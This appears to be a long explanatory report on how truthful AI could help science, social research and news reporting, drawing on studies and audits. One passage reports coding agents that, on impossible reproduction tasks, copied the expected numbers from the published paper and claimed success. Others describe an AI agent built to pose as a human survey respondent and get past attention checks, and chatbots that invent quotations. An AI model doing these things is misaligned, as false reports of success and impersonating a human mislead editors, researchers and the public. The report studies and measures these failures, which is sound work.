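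The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested promising hypotheses on small datasets, often made up or picked by hand, and abandoned them when the first results were poor. Both used less than half of their budget for the model. After trying a handful of signals inside a certain kind of model, one agent concluded that no such signal could do what the researchers wanted. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed examples to a general claim.

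Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents started with impressive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. One agent noticed that its main finding seemed to have reversed, checked the statistics and traced the reversal to an error. This suggests that truthfulness won't be enough, because an agent can report its experiments honestly and still produce a bad paper if it chose the wrong experiments.

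The AI reviewers had noticed many of the problems. One objected that six failed statistics didn't establish the general conclusion, which was almost exactly Nguyen's complaint. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments, and one of the final papers was so hedged that its reviewer struggled to see what the result was. It's unclear how good the AI reviewers were. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, but neither paper deserved it, so a tool that rejected everything would have looked just as good. An outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight.

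Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the problem probably wasn't specific to Claude. More capable models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them.

AI seems to do better when a quick laboratory test can show whether each idea works. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets. More than 20 per cent of the designs worked, though the rate ranged from 0 to 90 per cent depending on the target. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40 per cent of the designs for one target worked, compared with 3.7 per cent for human entrants in an earlier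 competition. At those rates, a laboratory would on average need to test two or three of Claude's designs to find one that worked, and about 27 of the competitors'. These are the company's own figures, and the competition's entrants may not have been the best protein designers available. But a laboratory can test a design without trusting it first, so a wrong design uses up only one test.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

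Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) describes a series of repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats are close to the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

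Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases and asked them to find interesting new ones. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked 20 to study more closely. One agent noticed the repeats and filed a report. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding preliminary.

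Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. He had come across the enzymes in 2022 and is listed as a co-inventor on a 2023 patent application that covers them. He had also used Claude heavily in his work and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper about the enzymes. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that journalists examined messages and other material that seemed to confirm this. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems.

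Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that the company had already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claimed only that Claude had recognised the repeats and an additional protein. Mestre said his group had recognised those too, more than a year before.

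Both sides could be telling the truth. The system may have been new to the published literature but familiar to a few specialists, and two groups searching the same public databases may well find the same thing. Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. According to the account in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he thought it more plausible that human scientists had given the search more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin also pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists and experts in the field.

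Publishing the exact prompts and the agents' records would help to show how much direction the agents had, but not whether anything in Claude's training had pointed it towards the repeats. To find that out, outsiders would need to inspect the training data. Asking Claude wouldn't help much, because a language model generally can't trace an idea to the text it learnt it from.

Because of the dispute, Mestre is moving his projects away from Claude, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to such tools. Two mathematicians had earlier accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and OpenAI denied it. Even a scientist who believes everything an AI system tells her may refuse to share her work with it, and then it can't check her draft or witness her experiment.

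### Producing claims and checking them

Catalini and colleagues predicted that checking would become scarcer than production. How well that describes science so far depends on the field.

| Work | Producing it | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | 88 hours | 17 hours to write in Lean and verify |
| An average result among the 722 manuscripts | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing | Months or years of expert review for a major result without a Lean proof |
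| The two AI research papers | 6 days each | Days of an expert's time, and both failed |
| The enzyme system | 21 hours of searching | Laboratory work that is still going on |

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports the Navier–Stokes figures, which come from OpenAI. They suggest that checking a proof's logic can be faster than finding the proof, as long as the model can also write it in Lean. When it can't, checking is the bottleneck. If a specialist needed one week for each of the 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about 14 years, and perhaps only a few people in the world are qualified to read some of them.

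The agents in Kirgis's experiment had the opposite problem. Their AI reviewers could identify what was wrong, but the agents couldn't come up with anything better, so faster checking would have helped them little. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says most of the work in biology lies between finding an interesting pattern and turning it into useful knowledge. Much of that work consists of experiments that no AI system can yet do by itself.

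More truthful AI would therefore save the most labour in fields where AI already produces plausible results faster than people can read them. As with the researcher and her review of 200 claims, mathematicians would save time only if they knew how often the model was wrong. A model that made some mistakes would still help if it could reliably identify which of its unformalised proofs were doubtful, because mathematicians could check those first, especially any that other proofs depend on.

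## What could truthful AI do for the social sciences?

People can react to what social scientists publish about them, whereas a solvent boils at the same temperature whatever chemists publish about it. If a poll shows a candidate 20 points ahead, some of her supporters may not bother to vote, and the result will be closer than the poll suggested. Social science data also often consist of people's own words, which somebody has to interpret using concepts such as hostility or populism that competent researchers define differently. The effects social scientists study are usually small, so an error of a few percentage points can hide a real effect or create a false one.

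Besides searching the literature, social scientists now use AI to label texts, rerun published analyses and even stand in for the people they study.

### Labelling texts

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether supporters of party B post more hostile messages than supporters of party A. She has 50,000 posts from each side. A few years ago she would have paid students to read a sample and label each post as hostile or not. Now she can give a language model her definition of "hostile" and have it label all 100,000.

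Suppose 30 per cent of each party's posts are hostile. The model catches 80 per cent of the hostile posts from each party, but it wrongly flags 10 per cent of party A's harmless posts and 20 per cent of party B's, perhaps because party B's supporters are more sarcastic.

| Share of all posts | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile and flagged | 24% | 24% |
| Harmless but flagged | 7% | 14% |
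| Reported as hostile | 31% | 38% |

She would report a 7-point difference that doesn't exist. Collecting more posts wouldn't help, because the model would keep making the same kind of mistake, and the larger sample would only make her more confident.

A real difference could produce the same figures. If the true rates were 30 and 40 per cent, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of each party's harmless posts, she would again get 31 and 38 per cent. She can't tell from the labels alone whether the parties differ by 10 points or not at all.

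In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models' labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science that already had reference labels, mostly from people, and had 18 models label the same texts using several differently worded prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if a model's labels showed a statistically significant difference that the reference labels didn't, missed one that the reference labels showed, or reversed its direction.

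The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31 per cent of the time and the smallest about half the time, giving equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. Random labels would have led to wrong conclusions 53 per cent of the time, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance. GPT-4o, the best of the 18, found a false difference in 26 per cent of the cases where there was none. When there was a real difference, GPT-4o missed it 32 per cent of the time and reversed its direction 4 per cent of the time.

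Even labels that scored 96 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy led to wrong conclusions 16 per cent of the time on one task. As in the example above, it matters whether the errors fall more heavily on one group. Results close to the threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable. Some of these wrong conclusions are trivial, since a result that moves from just above the threshold to just below it counts as wrong even if the estimate has barely changed. The models are also old now, and newer ones presumably make fewer errors.

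A researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of the two produced a statistically significant difference. Baumann and colleagues call getting a wrong result this way "LLM hacking", whether it is deliberate or accidental. The name comes from "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. They recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results for every combination they try.

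### Correcting the labels by hand

The political scientist can measure her model's error by having people label a random sample of 200 posts from each party. In party B's sample, the model would flag about 38 per cent of posts and people would flag about 30. She would then subtract 8 points from the model's figure for all 50,000 posts. For party A she would subtract 1 point, and the false difference would disappear. Baumann and colleagues tested more elaborate versions of this idea, including a method called design-based supervised learning.

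The size of the hand-labelled sample limits the precision of the correction. With 200 hand-labelled posts per party, her estimate of the difference would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so she would probably miss a real difference of 5 points. Using only the 400 hand labels, the margin would be about 9 points, so the model's 100,000 labels reduce it by about 1 point.

The same trade-off appeared in the tests. Corrections reduced false positives to the normal level but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was around 10 per cent.

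A more accurate model would be far more useful. Suppose it caught 98 per cent of hostile posts and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of party A's harmless posts and 2 per cent of party B's. The same 400 hand labels would give her a margin of about 2.5 points. Without a model, she would need about 2,500 hand labels per party for the same margin. She would still need some hand labels to check that the model is accurate.

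### Simulated respondents

Some researchers want to use AI to replace survey respondents as well as labellers. Simulating thousands of respondents, each with a profile such as a 58-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, costs much less than running a real survey.

An accurate simulation of a misinformed person has to produce false answers. When Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults which country Greenland belongs to, only 63 per cent chose Denmark. If every simulated American chose Denmark, the simulation would misrepresent the public even though each answer was true. The test of truthfulness should therefore apply to the researcher's claim that 63 per cent of Americans would say "Denmark", rather than to each simulated answer.

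Current models do badly on this test. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compares three of its surveys from early 2026 with simulated versions, in which Claude Opus 4.6 played a "digital twin" of each respondent. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results were off by an average of 12 percentage points.

| Share who would say this | Real people | Simulated people |
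|---|---|---|
| The First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press (true) | 52% | 98% |
| They approve of Donald Trump's performance as president | 34% | 46% |
| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |
| They have a favourable view of Israel (Republicans and those leaning Republican) | 58% | 95% |
| They are likely to follow the World Cup (Hispanic adults) | 43% | 97% |

In the last two rows, the model turned a common view within a group into a nearly universal one. The simulated public was also too well informed. According to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), real people answered 13 factual questions correctly about half the time and simulated people about 80 per cent of the time. Pew had told the model that its characters could realistically be ignorant or mistaken. But when the model portrayed a character as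 not knowing an answer, it nearly always chose "not sure" rather than a wrong answer. Social scientists who study false beliefs need simulated people who hold them, and the model rarely produced any.

Researchers can't easily correct for simulation errors that change with the model. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it was, while Claude made it look more moderate. Better instructions might have produced better simulations, and Pew has a stake in the outcome because it runs surveys of real people.

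The best recent evidence for simulation comes from the less ambitious task of choosing survey questions. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which of 22 new questions would be worth asking in a survey of the Baltimore area. They had GPT-4.1 simulate each of the previous year's 1,271 respondents, using their earlier answers. They registered its predictions in July 2026, before anyone had answered the new questions, so the model couldn't have memorised the results.

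The model was good at ranking the questions by average answer. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For differences between city and county residents, the correlation was 0.88. The model predicted those differences in a random half of the real respondents almost as well as the other half did.

The model couldn't reliably predict which questions would produce the most varied answers, or which would divide conservatives from liberals. The political failure is partly explained by the questions, which were mostly about local matters such as shops and walking, on which conservatives and liberals hardly differed. Individual predictions could also be far off. The model predicted that 64 per cent of people had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5 per cent had.

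These findings are compatible with Pew's. A simulation can predict that one question will get higher answers than another even if it gets both figures wrong. That may be enough to choose questions for a survey, but it isn't enough to report what the public thinks. Bafna and colleagues cite a similar pattern in work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, where models predicted the direction and relative size of effects in survey experiments but systematically overestimated how large the effects were. A researcher could use such predictions to decide which of ten messages to test on real people, but not to report how well the best one works.

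### Rerunning published studies

Many social scientists publish their data and code. Other researchers can run the code to check whether it produces the numbers in the paper, which is called computational reproduction. The work is slow because the code may need outdated software or look for files in a folder on the author's computer. *PaperRepro* (2026) mentions a project in which 347 researchers were needed to reproduce 110 papers.

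*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a large-scale exercise in which Brodeur and colleagues (2025) compared how well human-only teams, AI-assisted teams, and AI-led teams with minimal human guidance could check whether social science results were reproducible. The AI-led teams did much worse than the other two.

AI agents have improved considerably since then. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. The agents had no human help and couldn't search the web.

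| Agent | Results correct | Papers with every result correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 93.4% | 78.0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 62.1% | 35.8% |

On an earlier social science test, the best agent had scored 36.6 per cent. Much of Claude Code's advantage over Codex came from repairing code that wouldn't run. Even so, an editor who used Claude Code to check whole papers, which averaged four results each, would get at least one wrong result in about a fifth of them.

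The agents would probably score lower than this on ordinary archives, because apart from ten tasks, the researchers included only results that they had already reproduced three times by hand.

The ten exceptions reveal more about truthfulness. These tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. Both agents did this every time when they had only the available data and code. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code's success rate fell to 63 per cent and Codex's to 90 per cent. When they failed, they tended to take the expected numbers from the paper.

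Alizadeh and colleagues also told Claude Code and Codex to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones, as a researcher might do in good faith. With this instruction, Claude Code was right on 70 per cent of the impossible tasks and Codex on 60 per cent. The instruction seems to have made Codex worse, but not Claude Code, which had already done slightly worse with the paper alone. With ten tasks and three attempts at each, small differences mean little.

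A false report of success is worse than no report, because it may lead an editor to publish the paper. The obvious remedy is to keep the paper from the agent and have someone else compare the agent's numbers with the published ones. The agent would lose little, since reading the paper raised Claude Code's overall success rate by only about 1 percentage point.

Reproduction can't show that a study's conclusion is true. If the political scientist published her uncorrected labels and code, an agent could reproduce her figures of 31 and 38 per cent exactly.

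### Survey answers that no person wrote

Social scientists who want to survey real people rather than simulations may still get answers from AI, because many of them recruit participants through websites that pay people a small fee for each survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete online surveys while posing as an invented person. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless participants.

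Westwood also examined seven national polls, with about 1,600 respondents on average, from the last week of the 2024 presidential election. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers per poll would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. Fifty-two answers are about 3 per cent of a poll that size, but all the fake answers would have to favour the same candidate. He noted that pollsters who recruit people by sampling postal addresses are probably immune.

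Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an AI agent that can complete one survey may not last on a commercial platform, which tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. They see no evidence yet of serious damage to real research. One of them works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and another used to advise it.

The best measurements so far suggest that how often AI agents answer online surveys depends heavily on the platform. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Only five tests were good at telling the two apart. They check for unnatural typing, responses to hidden instructions that only software would read, and abilities that few people have. Of the people surveyed in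 person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. On the seven platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on a version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

A person who pastes in text from elsewhere can also fail the tests, so not everyone who failed was an AI agent. The tests may also miss people who write their own answers with some help from a chatbot. Such help may be common even on Prolific. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study there in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question.

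Suspect answers can change a study's results. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests rated it much more acceptable than those who passed. Mechanical Turk participants gave an average rating well above that of people who took the survey in person, but once the researchers removed the suspect answers, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

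One defence is to make cheating unprofitable. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that evaded the ones it faced, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That cost will probably fall. Pew Research Center limits how much a cheat can earn. It chooses its panel members at random, gives each one account and sends them fewer than two surveys a month. Someone who used AI to answer them could earn about $22 a month, compared with a hypothetical $30,000 from running five accounts on open survey sites. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep changing their tests, so that cheats can't prepare for them.

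Truthful AI would provide a simpler defence. Westwood included a question that told humans to type one number and language models to type another. His agent gave the human answer every time, as did most of the other models he tried. If a truthfulness standard prohibited AI systems from claiming to be human to people who didn't know they were AI, a single question would catch every system that complied. Researchers could still use simulated respondents, because someone who asks a model to play a voter isn't deceived by the result. But a cheat could switch to a model that didn't meet the standard, so surveys would still need other defences.

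### Questions of fact and questions of meaning

Researchers can check the answers to some of these tasks. They can run code to see whether it produces the published number, and survey people to see whether a simulation predicted their answers correctly. Whether a participant is human is also a matter of fact, even when it is hard to establish.

Other tasks depend on interpretation. Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to work out which questions each study had tried to answer, using only its data and code. Claude Code's answers matched those of human readers 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with its 93.4 per cent for reproducing numbers. The readers had sometimes disagreed and had to discuss the paper to settle on an answer.

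Whether a post mentions taxes is close to a matter of fact, but whether it is polite often isn't. In two of the datasets that Baumann and colleagues used, people's agreement about politeness was only 0.26 and 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers removed texts on which people disagreed, which gave them clear answers to test the models against but left out the most disputable cases. When readers disagree about a post, a model could truthfully predict that three in five would find it rude, but simply calling the post rude would be overclaiming.

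Whether the difference the political scientist found is false also depends on how she defines hostility. Her model wrongly flagged more of party B's posts because they were sarcastic, but those flags were errors only because her definition excluded sarcasm. A colleague who thinks sarcasm is hostile could accept many of the same flags and conclude that party B's supporters really are more hostile. A truthful system could report both results with their definitions, but the researchers would still have to argue about which definition to use.

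## What could truthful AI do for news reporting?

Someone who hears about an earthquake wants to know the same day how many people have died. A truthful AI system could give her the latest figure, tell her who published it and when, and warn her that it will probably rise. It could also help journalists find and check information for their reports, identify the fake pictures that spread afterwards, and correct the false claims.

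Many people already ask chatbots about the news, though few depend on them. Weekly use rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, which summarises the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 45 countries and territories. Only 1 per cent of people called chatbots their main source of news. Users most often asked follow-up questions about a story (42 per cent), and a third used chatbots to check whether a source was reliable. Ofcom, the British media regulator, reports in *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* that 21 per cent of adults had used AI for news in the past month.

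### What the audits measured

Researchers audit chatbots by asking them set questions and grading the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which reports a large audit it ran with the BBC. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and later worked with NPR, an American public broadcaster, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The other two audits here are *Introducing NewsBench*, by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity.

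| Audit | Questions | Who graded the answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | 30 questions that audiences had asked, put to 4 chatbots in 14 languages | Journalists at 22 broadcasters | 45% had a significant problem |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 3 prompts about each of 10 false claims, put to 10 chatbots | NewsGuard | 35% repeated the false claim |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | 3,136 questions, put to 4 chatbots | Its own AI model | 36% of answers about elections had a factual error |
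| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 2 questions about each of 15 false claims, put to 6 chatbots | NPR | About 75% rebutted the claim |
| Full Fact, July–September 2026 | 22 questions, put to 5 chatbots every day for ten weeks | Full Fact | Usually right, but not consistently |

The audits counted different things, so the drop from 45 to 25 per cent in a year doesn't show that the failure rate fell. In the EBU audit, an answer with the right death toll and a useless link could count as having a significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, affecting 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent had significant problems with accuracy. Google's Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, and without it the overall figure would have been about 34 per cent instead of 45.

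The questions differed too. The EBU asked ordinary ones, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. NewsGuard based every prompt on a false claim then in circulation. A third of its prompts asked neutrally about the claim, a third assumed it was true, and a third tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. NewsGuard's result is useful for judging how well chatbots resist falsehoods, but it doesn't mean that 35 per cent of ordinary news answers are false.

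Even the ranking of the chatbots depends on the audit. Gemini did worst in the EBU audit, but The Decoder reports that it came second in NewsGuard's, repeating 17 per cent of the false claims. Anthropic's Claude came first with 10 per cent, while ChatGPT repeated 40 per cent. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that in Forum AI's audit nine months later, ChatGPT was the most accurate, scoring 91 per cent, while Claude scored only 59. The companies had updated their models in the meantime, so some of the change may be real. But NewsGuard gave each chatbot only 30 prompts, so its score for each one is imprecise.

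Every grader also had an interest in the outcome or a weakness as a judge. The EBU's members compete with chatbots for audiences and want governments to regulate them. Forum AI describes its answers as "expert-judged", but The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that an AI model, which experts helped build, did the grading. Forum AI reported that 90 per cent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer could fail by citing a state-owned outlet, even though Chinese state media may be the best source for what the Chinese government has said. Anthropic replied that it would welcome reviewing the underlying data.

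### Is the news getting more accurate?

Results from a single organisation are easier to compare. NewsGuard sorts answers by whether they repeat a false claim, rebut it or do neither. The table combines its August 2025 results with its reports for June (NewsGuard, 2025) and July (*July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025). The rebuttal figures for both Augusts were calculated by subtracting the other two figures from the total.

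| Month | Repeated the claim | No answer | Rebutted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's headline reported that the rate of false information had nearly doubled, from 18 to 35 per cent. The share of correct rebuttals also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent. Chatbots had gained access to web search and stopped declining to answer. For every hundred prompts, users got 17 more false answers and 14 more rebuttals, which leaves them worse off if a false answer does at least as much harm as a rebuttal does good. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26 to 35 per cent, a much smaller increase than the one in the headline.

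The rate of false answers also jumped by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as it had risen over the whole year. NewsGuard thinks July's rate may have been low because there were fewer fast-moving stories. When the rate varies this much from month to month, comparing two Augusts can't establish a trend.

The BBC made the fairest comparison over time, between the chatbot answers it assessed from December 2024 and those from mid-2025. The share with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent, which is probably a real improvement. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 per cent, which could be due to chance, given that there were 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The BBC had also switched to the free version of several chatbots, which may have hidden some of the progress.

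TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the Full Fact audit, describes chatbots whose answers to the same question changed from day to day, a problem that a single round of questions would miss. When Full Fact asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots said 2022 on some days and, on others, correctly said 2025, the year the women's team won the European Championship. A reader who asks once cannot tell whether the answer is outdated, because, according to Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, right and outdated answers came in the same confident tone.

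### Compared with a search engine

A chatbot that fails a quarter of the time may still be better than what its users would otherwise have read. The EBU audit doesn't show whether it is, because the journalists didn't grade search results or their own broadcasters' articles in the same way. NPR did compare chatbots with search engines, which makes its small audit unusually informative.

After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine in June 2026, pro-Russian outlets claimed that Ukraine had done it. The researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all six chatbots replied that it hadn't. Across all the questions, search engines failed to challenge the false claim more often than chatbots did, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. A search that passed could still have misled someone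 who clicked on the wrong link.

The standard for chatbots in this comparison was also easy, because any challenge to the claim was enough. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR called such answers "muddled" and left them out of the 75 per cent that rebutted the claim, but they didn't count as complete failures.

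The AI summaries that now appear above search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary links. Google's summaries rebutted most of the false claims, but Microsoft Bing's failed to rebut most of the ones they covered. So people who have never used a chatbot may be getting the least reliable AI answers. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Microsoft said that its answers were grounded in search results. The failed searches that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary.

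The audit covered only 15 false claims, all in English and spread by Russia, China or Iran, so it provides little evidence about local politics or health news. Its result is broadly consistent with the British trial described earlier, in which people learnt about as much from chatbots as from a search engine. In both studies, the chatbots were at least as good as the usual alternative, despite making many mistakes.

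### Why breaking news is difficult

Forum AI found accuracy problems in 44 per cent of answers about breaking news and 26 per cent of answers about subjects that change slowly. Similarly, in the EBU audit, 47 per cent of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of answers about the number of World Cup hosts.

A death toll can be correct in the morning and wrong by evening, and the old figure stays on the web alongside the new one. A chatbot that searches for the toll may find articles from different days and combine them. In May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died, Microsoft's Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that he was the current pope and also gave the date of his death. In September 2026, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

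Chatbots can also make mistakes when they do their own arithmetic on up-to-date figures. When Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, subtracted the 2,316 who had arrived in July and answered 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included arrivals on 1 August. Giving the official figure for the end of June would have avoided the mistake, and if Gemini had shown its calculation, a reader could have spotted the extra day.

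Many of these answers would be true if they attached a date to every fact that can change. An answer that says "at least 1,700 deaths reported by Sunday evening" instead of "1,700 people died" stays true when the toll reaches 3,000. Sometimes the only truthful answer is that nobody knows yet. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini, like the other chatbots, never simply said so and tried to fill the gap with explanation. The EBU recorded only 17 refusals across all 3,113 questions in its audit.

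### Articles written for chatbots

In the first hours of a news story, there may be few reliable reports. Researchers call this gap a data void, and propagandists can fill it. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* puts its output in 2024 at 3.6 million articles promoting 207 false claims, or about 17,000 for each claim. So many versions add little for human readers, but they make a chatbot that searches the web more likely to come across one.

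A claim may also look credible because it has been copied many times. NewsGuard concluded from its July 2025 audit that chatbots seemed to treat frequent repetition as a sign of agreement between sources. In August 2025, it asked ten chatbots whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six repeated the quotation as fact, though a Russian influence operation had invented it. A more careful system would trace copied articles to their origin and count them as one source. Blocking known propaganda sites is a weaker defence. After Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's sites directly, it cited the network's posts on a Russian social media platform instead.

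Governments that control their own media can get false claims into chatbots' answers without a secret network. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten false claims that favoured China. With neutral and leading prompts, the chatbots repeated the claims 24 per cent of the time in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but when asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Chinese state media.

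The results varied by subject as well as language, with the chatbots repeating 35 per cent of claims about Taiwan and 20 per cent of claims about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little of Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media as the main source. They also cite research in *Nature* that found almost a quarter of the material on Chinese leaders and institutions in a widely used training dataset closely matched state-coordinated wording. If a model has already learnt from such propaganda, better web search would not completely solve the problem.

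A chatbot can avoid repeating propaganda by refusing to discuss it, but the refusal may also help the propagandist. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to rebut pro-China claims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. Most of the difference came from the Chinese chatbots refusing to answer questions the Chinese government considers sensitive. By the definitions used earlier, such a chatbot could be perfectly truthful and still leave its users with no answer to the state's version of events.

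Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* audited six chatbots on BBC stories from six regions and found that nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English, although only one of the regional services published in English. The chatbots performed worse in Hindi. English sources may give figures or quotations that differ from those in the original local report, so an answer in Hindi can misstate an Indian story even without propaganda.

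### Helping journalists

Journalists can use AI to transcribe interviews, search large sets of documents and recognise claims that somebody has already checked. The AI's truthfulness matters more when the journalist can't easily check the result.

Suppose a minister says on the radio that crime has halved. Claim-matching software transcribes the statement, compares it with a database of past fact checks and finds one from March about the same claim in different words. A fact-checker reads both and decides whether the old verdict still applies. If the match is wrong, she loses a few seconds. Transcription errors are also easy to correct, as long as she checks each quotation against the recording before printing it, since a missing "not" would reverse its meaning.

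Searching documents is riskier for a reporter because she can't see what the software has missed. If 20 of 10,000 leaked emails mention a bribe and the software finds 16, she can check those 16 but won't know about the other four. If one of the four clears the person she is about to accuse, her article could be unfair even if every sentence in it is accurate. A truthful system could at least tell her which files it had failed to read and how often it misses relevant emails in tests.

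Copying a chatbot's account of events would be much more dangerous for her. In the EBU audit, 12 per cent of the answers that contained direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations. If she used ten such answers and the errors were independent, there would be about a 72 per cent chance that at least one had this kind of problem. When asked about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity invented two quotations and reworded a third, in which a union leader had spoken of "savage pay cuts". The reworded quotation had the same general meaning, so it would have been easy to believe.

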